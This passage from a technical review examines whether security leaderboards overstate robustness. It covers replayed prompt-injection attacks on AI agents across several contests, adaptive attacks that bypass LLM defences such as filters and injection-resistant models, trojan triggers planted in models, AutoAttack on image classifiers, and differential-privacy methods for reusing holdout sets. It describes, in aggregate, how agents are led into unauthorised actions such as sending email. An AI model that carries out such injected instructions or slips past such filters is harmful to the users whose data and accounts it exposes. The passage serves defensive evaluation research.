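Keeping only successes also distorts comparisons between targets, this time in favour of the strong ones. Few attacks succeed against a strong model, so the set contains few attacks suited to it. Of the 2,679 attacks, 44 were originally successes against Opus and 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least half of the 44 worked on Opus again, so they accounted for at least a third of all the replays that broke it, despite being 1.6% of the set. If the set had contained as many Opus attacks as Gemini attacks, and they had worked on Opus as often as the 44 did, Opus would have failed in at least 7% of replays.

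A model released after the contest has a further advantage, because nobody had searched for attacks on it. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, failed in only 16% of replays, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced 344 attacks chosen because they had already broken it, and Gemini 3 Pro faced none. This doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if all 344 had worked again, Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have failed on about 37% of the remaining attacks, so Gemini 3 Pro is probably more robust.

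An old set of attacks can eventually stop working. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed the Arena's human-written attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and none worked. They also used GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, to write new attacks for the same contest scenarios. Some of these succeeded, though fewer than 4%. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks by GPT-Red, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

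### The Agent Red Teaming benchmark

Zou's team at Gray Swan had built a more balanced set from an earlier contest, the company's 2025 challenge with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of the attempts succeeded. The researchers filtered these successes with a stricter judge model, then sampled up to five for each pair of model and scenario. The resulting Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark has 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so weak models do not dominate it as they do the later set.

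The researchers replayed the attacks on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One attack per scenario broke each model in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Ten attacks per scenario raised this to nearly 100% of scenarios for most models. The attacks also worked well on the two new models. Zou put the transfer rate at 15% to 50%, depending on the model, in a talk titled *Current State of AI Agent Security*.

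The two sets of figures are compatible. If a quarter of the attacks for a scenario work on a model, ten drawn at random will include at least one success about 94% of the time.

The two new models were also a fairly easy test of transfer. Their developers, Google and OpenAI, both had other models in the contest, and Zou and colleagues found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. A model from a company with no models in the contest would have been a harder test.

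### New goals

A saved attack rarely works unchanged on a new goal, because a message telling an agent to forward an email will not make it delete a file, so researchers look for templates that work on many goals with small changes. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one participant, that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The next most widely successful group worked in eight scenarios.

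These counts don't give a success rate because they leave out the times the template failed. Zou and colleagues give rates for a template from their own contest. With only the request changed, it broke Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of the scenarios tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 50%, and both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%. But the researchers chose both templates after seeing how widely they had succeeded, so either would probably do somewhat worse on a new list of goals.

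Many successful attacks do not spread across scenarios. Lambda sorted 1,433 winning attacks from Security Arena into ten groups by style of persuasion. Four groups, containing 46% of the attacks, each won in several scenarios and together won in 14 of the 21. Each of the other six groups was concentrated in a single scenario.

In another contest, LLMail-Inject, 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, later replayed attacks on models that had not been in the contest. The attack success rate was 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 58% on GPT-4o. When they adapted the attacks to other tasks, the rate was 37% on simple coding and 28% to 45% on file management. Only about 3,000 of the contest's 208,095 distinct prompts had triggered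 the action and evaded the defences, so rates this high presumably come from a selected set of attacks.

For automated attackers, the best evidence on new goals comes from *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. The researchers chose their main attacking model because it did best on familiar kinds of goals, and it reached 29% on unfamiliar ones. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar goals. A leaderboard built on the familiar goals would have ranked the chosen version higher, even though it did worse on the new ones.

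GPT-Red did better on unfamiliar scenarios. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which had different goals and settings from those in its training, and it broke GPT-5.1 more often than the human red-teamers had. The range of targets used in training seems to matter. In smaller experiments, attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others.

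### Contests with hidden rounds

Security Arena's contest, like Kaggle's, had a public stage and a hidden one. Twenty-two teams made 574 submissions, an average of 26 each, over 48 rounds in 27 days, according to Lambda's *Keeping 100k battles of untrusted agent code in their lane*. The public leaderboard covered ten scenarios, and the organisers then ran the entries on 21 hidden ones. Every entry used the same underlying model, so a different target model could not explain a change in rank.

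Two teams moved by 13 places or more, one down and one up. The team that fell had built an attacker that tried to recognise the scenario and then chose a specialised attack for it. The team that rose had used a general set of tactics regardless of the scenario. Lambda points out that the first design is the kind that memorises a public set of scenarios. These results are the clearest sign of overfitting in any of these contests, and the specialised attacks resemble the special cases in Gallego's programs.

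It still doesn't measure how large the overfitting was, because we can't tell from a fall in rank how many points of ASR the team lost. The hidden scenarios also came from a different source. By Lambda's account, participants had built the public ones and the organisers curated the hidden ones. Some teams will always move between two rankings. If these two had been unrelated, about four of the 22 teams should have moved at least 13 places. Only two did, which weakly suggests that the public ranking was somewhat related to the hidden one.

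Public and hidden rankings differed more in a contest outside security. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) compares the two rankings of teams that built AI agents. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.62 on the planning track and −0.13 on the execution track. The reported significance levels imply only about 11 teams per track, so the true correlation for execution could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5.

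Other security contests have had hidden or later rounds, but their published results do not isolate overfitting:

- LLMail-Inject had a second phase with stronger defences and a list that blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Participants received feedback in both phases, so neither was a sealed test, and the change of defences would have lowered success rates anyway.
- Kaggle's AI Agent Security contest shows entrants their scores against one guardrail (a filter that blocks suspicious actions) and keeps a second guardrail hidden. One entrant, Kim, in *AI Agent Security (Part 2)*, predicts that some high-scoring attacks will fail against the hidden one, but does not measure the drop.
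- The European Space Agency ran a Kaggle contest on finding trojans, which are hidden triggers that somebody has planted in a model. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports that the differences between the teams in 6th to 12th place on the private board were not statistically significant. Small moves between a public and a private board would therefore mean little.

An entrant can get a near-perfect score on one measure while barely improving on a closely related one, as happened in the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023. Entrants received language models with planted triggers, along with the outputs those triggers produced, and had to find the triggers. In the best run that *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the submitted inputs scored 0.987 for producing the right output but only 0.167 for similarity to the true triggers,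 compared with 0.14 for random guesses. Both scores are for the same submission on the same models, so the large gap between them did not come from testing on new data.

### How much of the drop is adaptive overfitting?

None of the drops measured so far shows how much adaptive overfitting there is on attack leaderboards, because a new target, harder goals, a different judge or the selection of past successes could explain each one.

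Security Arena comes closest to the needed comparison, because it ran the same teams' attackers on both reused and hidden goals. The team that fell 13 or more places probably overfit, given how its attacker worked. The other 21 teams may have overfit substantially or not at all.

The contest's records might allow an estimate of overfitting. They include 93,291 battles on the public scenarios and 18,422 on the hidden ones, and the organisers entered a baseline attacker. If that baseline ran on both sets, it could serve as the untuned comparison attack. Without one, the difference in difficulty between the two sets would hide most overfitting. In a separate test on the hidden scenarios, the baseline won more than 70% of battles in seven of them and fewer than 20% in nine. With that much variation, the difference between an attack's average over ten scenarios and its average over 21 others would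 have a standard error of about 13 points, even if nobody had tuned the attack, so a team whose ASR fell by ten points in the hidden round may not have overfitted.

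## Do defences that score well hold up against new attacks and inputs?

A defence can perform worse in use than its leaderboard score suggests, for three reasons. The board's attacks may be too weak to reveal the defence's failures. The designer may have tuned the defence to the board's test inputs. And the inputs in deployment may differ from those in the test.

Suppose a designer scores 40 versions of an image classifier on a leaderboard with 10,000 images and enters the highest-scoring one. Evaluators then measure its robust accuracy (accuracy under attack), changing one condition at a time.

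| Images | Attacks | Robust accuracy | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's own | The board's own | 70% | |
| Fresh, from the same source | The board's own | 69% | Tuning to the test inputs |
| The same fresh images | Stronger | 60% | Weak attacks |
| From deployment | Stronger | 48% | Shift in the data |

The leaderboard overstated the classifier's robustness in use by 22 points. Weak attacks account for nine of those points, the shift in inputs for twelve, and tuning to the test inputs for one. Only that last point is an overfitting gap and could therefore be adaptive overfitting. Even that point may be due to chance, because the difference between two scores on 10,000 images each has a standard error of about 0.65 points. The nine points from weak attacks are a minimum, because an even stronger attack might find more failures.

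A designer can also tune a defence to the board's attacks, which adds to the nine points and leaves the one point alone.

### Attacks that miss existing failures

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would change the classifier's output. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the classifier's weakness, so the attack fails and the defence looks robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described this problem in 2018 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Designers then began to test their defences with attacks fitted to them, but Croce and colleagues recount that Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020 that new fitted attacks could still break many of these defences.

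Nasr and colleagues think that researchers who defend language models have forgotten these lessons, and that their evaluations are worse than evaluations of image defences were a decade ago. Many papers test a defence on a fixed list of attack prompts that worked on an earlier model. Others run a general-purpose attack without adapting it to the defence.

Their study tested 12 defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, further training on known attacks, separate filter models, and checks that depend on a secret. For each defence, the researchers kept the original paper's evaluation procedure, sometimes added a benchmark, and chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. They could choose among gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human red-teamers, and they ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. They put no tight limit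 on computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence would break, not how much computing power that would take.

Two of the prompt-based defences had attack success rates as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks, but above 95% under a search fitted to the defence. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of fitted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. One of the defences that depend on a secret failed 76% of the time against a search that used no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the search used full information. Much of the original error therefore came from weak searching, which attackers could expose without inside information.

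A defence's score can depend heavily on the attacks used to test it. Meta SecAlign, an injection-resistant model, had an attack success rate of 2% on a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% under the fitted search.

Chance and reuse of the test set can't explain a rise in attack success from near zero to above 90%. Even the fitted attacks may have been too weak. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

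Nasr and colleagues warn that the percentages do not rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. A defence can also be useful even if it has a high attack success rate against attackers with unlimited effort. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### How AutoAttack works

Image researchers have a standard test that is much harder to pass than a list of old attacks. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses, runs four attacks in a fixed order:

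1. A gradient attack that adjusts its own step size and tries to reduce the classifier's confidence in the right label.
2. The same attack with a different objective, which still works if the classifier rescales its outputs.
3. An attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs and ignores gradients.

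Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, so an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This is stricter than averaging robust accuracy over the attacks. If two attacks each break a different 30% of the images, the average robust accuracy is 70%, but only 40% of the images survive both.

Nobody tunes AutoAttack to a particular defence, which makes its scores comparable and very repeatable. When Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was below 0.02 points. But a fixed test will overestimate the robustness of some defences, and the organisers try to limit this in three ways.

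First, they accept only classifiers that have useful gradients, always give the same answer for the same input, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

Second, AutoAttack warns when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reached. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient attacks, so if it does better, something has probably interfered with the gradients. The organisers added this warning after testing a defence called k-winners-take-all. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack lowered it to 18.5%. When the organisers restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of once, it fell to 7.4%.

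Third, the board ranks each defence by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found, including outsiders with attacks of their own.

### A fixed test as a target

The leading classifier on RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The leaderboard has 99 entries, none from after 2024. For 16 of them, another attack has produced a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did.

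For 11 of the 16 classifiers, AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points, or 13 images out of 10,000. The designers of those 11 had added one more strong attack to their own evaluations, and it succeeded on almost no additional images. For the other five, AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by 0.4 to 11.1 points. All five had an unusual component or combined several networks.

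The problem is especially clear in four entries, because each is an existing classifier from the board with an added component. Three use MeanSparse, which changes the signals inside a trained network, and one uses a neural ODE block, a layer based on differential equations. One of the MeanSparse entries is on RobustBench's separate board for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Added component and board | Original classifier, AutoAttack | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, strongest known attack |
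|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (first classifier) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (second classifier) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every case, the component raised robust accuracy as measured by AutoAttack, but a better-suited attack then brought it below that of the original classifier. Ranked by AutoAttack alone, the first MeanSparse entry would lead the CIFAR-10 board, and the neural ODE entry would be fifth instead of sixteenth. The board's automatic warning marks the neural ODE entry as potentially unreliable, but none of the MeanSparse entries.

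These designers may not have tuned anything to AutoAttack, because a single attempt can produce a component that happens to confuse it. Repeated attempts make this more likely, because a designer who tries 50 components and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack score will favour components that confuse the attacks as well as components that make the model more robust. Nasr and colleagues therefore urge designers not to treat their automated attacks as a target.

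For most entries, nobody has reported a figure below AutoAttack's. Serious attempts may have failed for some of them and never been made for others, so we can't use the 16 known cases to estimate how often AutoAttack is wrong.

The same concern applies to attacks. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the best two attacks on one defence commonly used to compare attacks differed by only 0.03 points, or three images. A new attack could take the lead there by suiting those three images.

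RobustBench also has boards for ordinary image damage, such as blur and noise, that involves no attacker. In May 2022 the organisers added a second set of damaged images to the ImageNet board, partly because existing models might have overfitted to the first, according to the release notes.

### Attacks outside the rules

A robust accuracy score covers only the changes that the board's rules allow. On the main CIFAR-10 board, an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 steps. If a classifier fails when the attacker may change pixel values by 12 steps or bend the image slightly, the failure comes from a different threat and doesn't make the score false. It is an example of the shift between test and deployment.

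*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much robustness survives new attacks and inputs. It tested 706 classifiers, most of them trained to resist small pixel changes, on six kinds of attack they had not been trained against and 23 kinds of altered or new images. To save time, it replaced AutoAttack with an attack about 32 times faster, which gave robust accuracies within 0.16 points of AutoAttack's on average.

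For CIFAR-10 classifiers trained under the main board's rule, the unfamiliar attacks lowered robust accuracy by an average of 18 points. The classifiers' original scores explained 98% of the variation in robustness to 12-step changes, but only 10% for an attack that bends the image and 2% for one limited by how different the image looks.

Rankings could therefore change a lot. A 2020 defence that came 70th under the familiar attack, with a robust accuracy of 53.8%, rose to third when Li and colleagues averaged over unfamiliar attacks and altered images. Its robust accuracy was 46.2% under the unfamiliar attacks, while the top-ranked classifier's fell from 70.7% to 35.8%. The board's order would be little help in choosing a defence for a setting where attackers don't keep to the 8-step limit.

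### Robust accuracy on fresh images

Researchers need new images from the same source, attacked in the same way, to detect tuning to the test images. The closest available set is CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues collected when they replicated CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.2, a later replication, adds 2,000 more.

Li and colleagues attacked hundreds of robust classifiers on both sets. Their results for CIFAR-10.1 fit a straight line closely:

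robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 ≈ 0.82 × robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 − 8.6 points.

The line maps 45% to 28% and 70% to 49%. These drops of 17 and 21 points are larger than the 3 to 15 points of ordinary accuracy that Recht and colleagues' classifiers lost.

The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.00 on CIFAR-10.2. Li and colleagues had trained many of the classifiers themselves, including weak ones, and a wide range of quality makes any correlation look stronger. But when they kept only classifiers from the leaderboard or published papers, the ones that years of competition on the same images could have affected, the old score still explained 97% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1.

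The slope of 0.82 is more worrying because it means that the classifiers with the highest robust accuracy lose the most points. For ordinary accuracy, the same classifiers had a slope of about 1.1, and Recht and colleagues took a slope above one on that measure as evidence against overfitting. The slope falls below one only for the score that the leaderboard uses for ranking, a pattern that adaptive overfitting could produce.

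On the probit scale, the classifier that starts at 70% still loses more than the one that starts at 45% (0.55 units against 0.45), so the 100% limit on accuracy doesn't explain its larger loss either. However, the better classifier keeps a larger share of its original score (70% against 63%).

Li and colleagues also added artificial frost to the original CIFAR-10 test images and attacked those, and the comparison suggests a more ordinary cause. The table shows what their fitted lines predict for the two classifiers.

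| Test images | Classifier with 45% on CIFAR-10 | Classifier with 70% on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images) | 28% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10.2 (new images) | 30% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 with frost (old images) | 29% | 50% |
| CINIC (images taken from ImageNet) | 25% | 40% |

Adding frost to the old images lowers robust accuracy almost as much as switching to a new set of images does, and it also lowers the better classifier's accuracy more. Harder images can therefore produce the whole pattern even if no one tuned a defence to the test set. This doesn't rule out such tuning, because a defence fitted to the exact test images might lose that advantage when frost covers them.

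The size of the fall also suggests that most of it came from a shift to harder images. If designers had fixed a million classifiers in advance and scored them all on 10,000 images, probably none of the scores would be wrong by more than about three points. Feedback can raise that limit, but it would take an extraordinary amount to produce a gap of around 20 points in every classifier, including those that Li and colleagues trained for the study. A point or two of overfitting is still possible, because slightly more overfitting in the better classifiers would only make the fitted line less steep.

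Researchers can also use the line to check a single defence. A classifier that scores 70% on CIFAR-10 should score about 49% on CIFAR-10.1. If it scores 43%, something has gone wrong that didn't affect its rivals, since chance alone should move a score on 2,000 images by only about a point. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes a similar check for ordinary accuracy, as a safeguard against adaptive overfitting. The two classifiers checked this way scored 44% and 55% on CIFAR-10.1, better than the usual trend predicted.

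A low result in such a check is a reason to investigate, but overfitting may not be the cause. In Li and colleagues' study, adding a common kind of noise to the images lowered one defence's robust accuracy by 46 points, compared with an average of 9. That defence had a specific weakness to noise that new images without noise would not have exposed.

### Robust overfitting during training

Researchers also use the term "robust overfitting" for a problem that occurs before anyone submits a defence. Most leading image defences rely on adversarial training, in which the designer attacks each training image and teaches the classifier to label the altered version correctly. Ordinary training can usually continue for a long time without harm. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, however, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that overfitting to the training set during adversarial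 training substantially harmed robust performance on four image datasets and under two kinds of perturbation.

The usual sign is that robust accuracy on test images begins to fall partway through training while the classifier continues to improve on the training images, as Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues describe in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*. The simplest remedy is to stop training early. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, this works better than most of the improved training methods researchers had proposed. Rebuffi and colleagues got large gains from varying the training images and averaging the network's weights over time. Stutz (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, still called the problem poorly understood.

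Robust overfitting separates the training score from the test score, and adaptive overfitting separates the test score from the population score. A classifier can suffer badly from the first and have no trace of the second. Suppose it has a robust accuracy of 90% on its training images, 50% on the test images and 50% on fresh ones. The test score has correctly exposed the problem, and the leaderboard is right. (The terms are easy to confuse, because Xu and Liu also write of "robust overfitting" when they mean inflation of the test score.)

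Early stopping, the remedy for robust overfitting, can still cause adaptive overfitting if the designer uses test scores to decide when robust accuracy has peaked. A designer who saves the network after each of 100 training rounds and picks the version with the best test score is choosing among 100 entries. If those entries were unrelated, luck would add about 1.2 points to the winner's score on 10,000 images. Successive versions of one network are similar, so the real bonus should be smaller, and choosing the version on separate validation images removes it from the test score.

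Training settings offer many more such choices. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports that a slight change in weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's weights small, can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7 points, which could outweigh the benefit of a new defence. A designer who tunes such settings for a new method but leaves the rival at its defaults may credit the method with the effect of the settings. This misleads readers about which idea works, but it isn't overfitting, because the resulting lead can hold up on fresh images.

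### Which error matters more?

The evidence so far suggests that weak attacks are a bigger problem than overfitting to the test images. Attacks fitted to a specific defence raised attack success rates by more than 90 percentage points for some language model defences, and lowered the robust accuracy of a few RobustBench entries by 2 to 11 points. No study has shown that tuning to the test images inflates robust accuracy by even one point. A researcher with a week to check a new defence should probably use it to attack the defence.

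But this evidence comes from a period when people designed most defences by hand. The CIFAR-10 board has 99 entries, so even if designers had tried 100 versions of each, they would have tested about 10,000 in all. An automated system could now test that many versions of a single defence in private. Gallego's experiment with automatically written programs shows that an automated search can fit a small test quickly, though it didn't involve defences.

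Automated tuning would probably worsen both overfitting to the test images and the overestimates caused by weak attacks, and the overestimates might still be the larger error. An automated search for higher AutoAttack scores will keep any change that raises the score. Components that interfere with AutoAttack have already raised leaderboard scores by 1 to 5 points, which is more than anyone has shown a designer can gain by tuning to the images. Their advantage persists on new images, so organisers who respond to automated tuning only by replacing the images would miss them.

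A little overfitting can change the ranking at the top of a leaderboard. The first two entries on the CIFAR-10 board are 0.61 points apart, so overfitting that inflated one score by a point could decide which is first. It would hardly affect the comparison between a classifier at 70% and one at 50%.

Reusing test inputs is a greater danger for language model defences because their tests are often much smaller. Stronger attacks would not remove the resulting error if the organisers ran them on the same few goals and again reported only the winner.

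## How can a noisy holdout be reused safely?

Organisers can protect a holdout set by adding random noise to the scores they return. The noise must hide the effect of any single test item but leave the score accurate enough to use. Researchers borrowed the method from differential privacy.

### What differential privacy requires

A scoring rule is differentially private if replacing any one item in the holdout set barely changes the probability of any result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, give the standard definition. A randomised algorithm *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

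P(*M*(*S*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*S*′) ∈ *O*) + δ

for every two datasets *S* and *S*′ that differ in one item, and every set *O* of possible outputs. The probabilities come only from the algorithm's own randomness. When ε is small, e^ε is close to 1, so the two datasets produce almost the same distribution of outputs. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

On a board with 1,000 items, replacing one item changes an entry's score by at most 0.1 percentage points. The organisers could add noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) with a scale of 1 point. Any given noisy score would then be at most e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely with one version of the item as with the other. An entrant would therefore learn very little from one score about whether the entry got that item right.

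An exact score has no such protection, although one item moves it by only 0.1 points. Replacing the item could make a score of 63.2% impossible, and no finite ε allows for that. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that the stability needed here is that of the probability distribution of outputs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that older definitions of stability can fail when an analyst runs several stable procedures in a row. The majority vote over random labellings exploits this weakness, since each exact score depends only slightly on each item but 100 scores together reveal a good deal.

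Differential privacy has two properties that make it suitable for leaderboards. Anything that an entrant computes from private scores is also private, including the next submission, so the organisers don't need to know the entrant's strategy. The privacy losses from successive scores add up predictably. In the simplest calculation, 100 scores with ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 10, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 22,000 and gives almost no protection. A more careful calculation gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of scores, as long as each ε is small.

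### From *n* queries to *n*²

The majority vote also shows why noise works better on large holdout sets. With 1,000 items and 100 random labellings, the vote gains about 7 points. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points would cut this to about 2, but entrants' scores would typically be off by several points. With 100,000 items and 100,000 labellings, the vote gains 21 points without noise, and noise of only 1 point cuts this to about 3.5.

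The vote relies on small differences between the scores of random labellings. On 100,000 items their standard deviation is only 0.16 points, so 1 point of noise drowns out most of the signal. When the noise has a standard deviation σ well above this spread, the vote gains approximately

0.11 × √*k* / (*n*σ).

With a fixed amount of noise, the gain therefore depends on √*k*/*n* instead of *k*/*n*, so doubling the holdout set quadruples the number of submissions needed to produce a given gain, instead of doubling it.

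This calculation covers one attack, but Dwork and colleagues' noisy method gives a similar benefit against every adaptive strategy. At a fixed accuracy, it handles roughly *n*² queries instead of *n*. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) improved the result. In the worst case, keeping *k* adaptive answers within α of their population values requires a holdout set of order *k*/α² with exact scores, but only √*k*/α² with noise, ignoring logarithmic factors.

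### The transfer theorem

This relies on the transfer theorem, a general result that if a scoring rule is differentially private and its answers are accurate for the holdout set, they are also accurate for the population. Both conditions are necessary, and Dwork and colleagues compare two extremes that each meet only one. Exact scores match the holdout set perfectly but have no privacy, while a rule that gives every entry the same score is perfectly private but useless.

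Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, state the theorem with explicit constants. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − β, every reported score is within α of the exact holdout score, and that the whole exchange with the entrants is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Then for any positive *c* and *d*, every reported score is within

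α + (e^ε − 1) + *c* + 2*d*

of the population score, except with probability at most β/*c* + δ/*d*. For example, let α and ε be 0.04, β and δ be 0.0001, and *c* and *d* be 0.005. All the scores are then within 9.6 points of their population values with probability at least 96%.

The proof uses a thought experiment in which the holdout set is replaced, after the last score is released, with a set drawn at random from the distribution of possible sets given the scores. The replacement has the same joint distribution with the scores as the original, so the scores should be equally accurate for both. They must therefore be close to the average over all the sets that could have produced them. Under differential privacy, the scores barely change the probability that any particular item is in the holdout, so this average is close to the population value. Adding the two distances gives the bound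 on how far the scores are from the population value.

### How Thresholdout works

Many submissions don't need a score from the holdout set, because the entrant already has a good estimate from public training data. Thresholdout, an algorithm that Dwork and colleagues published in 2015, uses this to reveal less about the holdout set. The organisers choose a threshold *T*, a noise scale σ and a budget *B*, which is the number of times the algorithm may return a value from the holdout set.

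1. Thresholdout draws Laplace noise of scale 2σ and adds it to *T*.
2. For each submission, it computes the average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. It adds fresh noise of scale 4σ to the threshold and compares the result with the difference between the two averages.
4. If the difference is no larger than the noisy threshold, it returns the training average and leaves the budget unchanged.
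5. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for step 1.

Suppose *T* is 4 points and σ is 0.25 points. An entry scores 71.0% on the training set and 69.5% on the holdout set, a difference of 1.5 points. If the two noise terms are +0.3 and −0.6, the threshold is 3.7 points, so the entry passes because its difference is smaller. The entrant gets back the 71.0% they already knew and learns only that it roughly matches the holdout score.

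Another entry scores 78.0% on the training set and 70.2% on the holdout set. The difference of 7.8 points exceeds the threshold, which is 5.2 with noise of +0.3 and +0.9, so the entry fails. Thresholdout adds noise of, say, −0.2 to the holdout average, returns 70.0%, and deducts one unit of budget. The entrant learns that the entry has overfitted to the training set and gets a usable estimate of its real performance.

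The threshold needs noise because replacing one item could otherwise turn a certain pass into a certain failure. An entrant could then learn about individual items by submitting many entries close to the threshold.

Thresholdout is better at checking scores than at ranking entries. In the example, an entrant could overfit to the training set by 3 points and usually get the inflated score back. Two entries with training scores of 74% and 71% could both have a population score of 71%, but the board would rank the first higher. Organisers who care about one-point differences need a smaller threshold, and more entries will fail the check.

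### The random-label experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 artificial data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, split equally into a training set and a holdout set. Because the labels were unrelated to the attributes, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

Their simulated analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on the training and holdout sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero on each. The analyst then built a classifier in which up to 500 of these attributes each voted on the label. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, but it did no better than guessing on 10,000 fresh points.

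Chance explains the whole 63%. About 500 of the 10,000 useless attributes should qualify by luck, and each is slightly correlated with the holdout labels because the analyst selected it partly on those labels. A vote among 500 such attributes should be right on about 63% of the holdout set. This is the same effect as in the majority vote over random labellings, but here it comes from a common procedure.

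When the analyst could use the holdout set only through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the analyst essentially did not overfit to it, and the reported accuracy was a valid estimate within that tolerance. In another run, the researchers gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, so the noise did not hide the real pattern.

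The experiment shows that the method can work, but the theorem doesn't cover the experiment. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires and drew it from a Gaussian distribution, for which the guarantee does not hold, according to their later overview. The experiment was far from meeting the theorem's conditions. For 10,000 queries at the same threshold and 95% confidence, the constants in the proof require about 7 million holdout items, even with a budget of one.

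### What happens when the budget runs out?

When the budget reaches zero, Thresholdout returns no more answers, even for entries that would have passed, because a pass also reveals something about the holdout set. Resetting the counter would not restore the privacy already lost, so the organisers have to collect a new holdout set or continue without a guarantee.

The budget limits failures far more tightly than queries. In the theorem, the number of holdout items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, but roughly with the square root of the number of failures when the budget is large. In principle, if almost all queries passed, a board could answer exponentially many of them relative to the number of holdout items.

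On a shared board, one entrant could use up everyone's budget by submitting badly overfitted entries, by accident or on purpose. Separate budgets for each entrant don't solve this if entrants can share results or open several accounts, because the total loss is what matters. The organisers can reduce waste by counting against the budget only entries whose training score is too high, a variant that Dwork and colleagues describe. They can also store each answer and return it whenever the same entry is resubmitted, so that nobody can average away the noise.

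A simpler rule, SparseValidate, returns only "pass" or "fail" and needs no noise. It works because a long list of answers with few failures contains little information. With at most six failures in 1,000 checks, there are about 1.4 × 10^15 possible lists of answers. On 10,000 holdout items, the chance that any one fixed entry's score is off by more than 5 points is about 4 × 10^−22, so applying the union bound to every possible list and every check gives a total risk well below 5%. Allowing a seventh failure would raise the bound above 5%. The drawback is that an entrant whose submission fails gets no corrected score.

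### How many items does a guarantee take?

The improvement from *n* to *n*² is a growth rate, so whether it helps on a real board depends on the constants. Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) found in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* that the noise guarantees then available were often worse than splitting the data and using a fresh part for every query. Jung and colleagues then reduced the necessary sample size considerably. The table applies their formula for Gaussian noise to a board where every score must be within 10 points of the population score, with 95% confidence overall.

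| Adaptive queries | Items needed with a fresh part for each query | Items needed with one reused set and noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41,000 | 80,000 |
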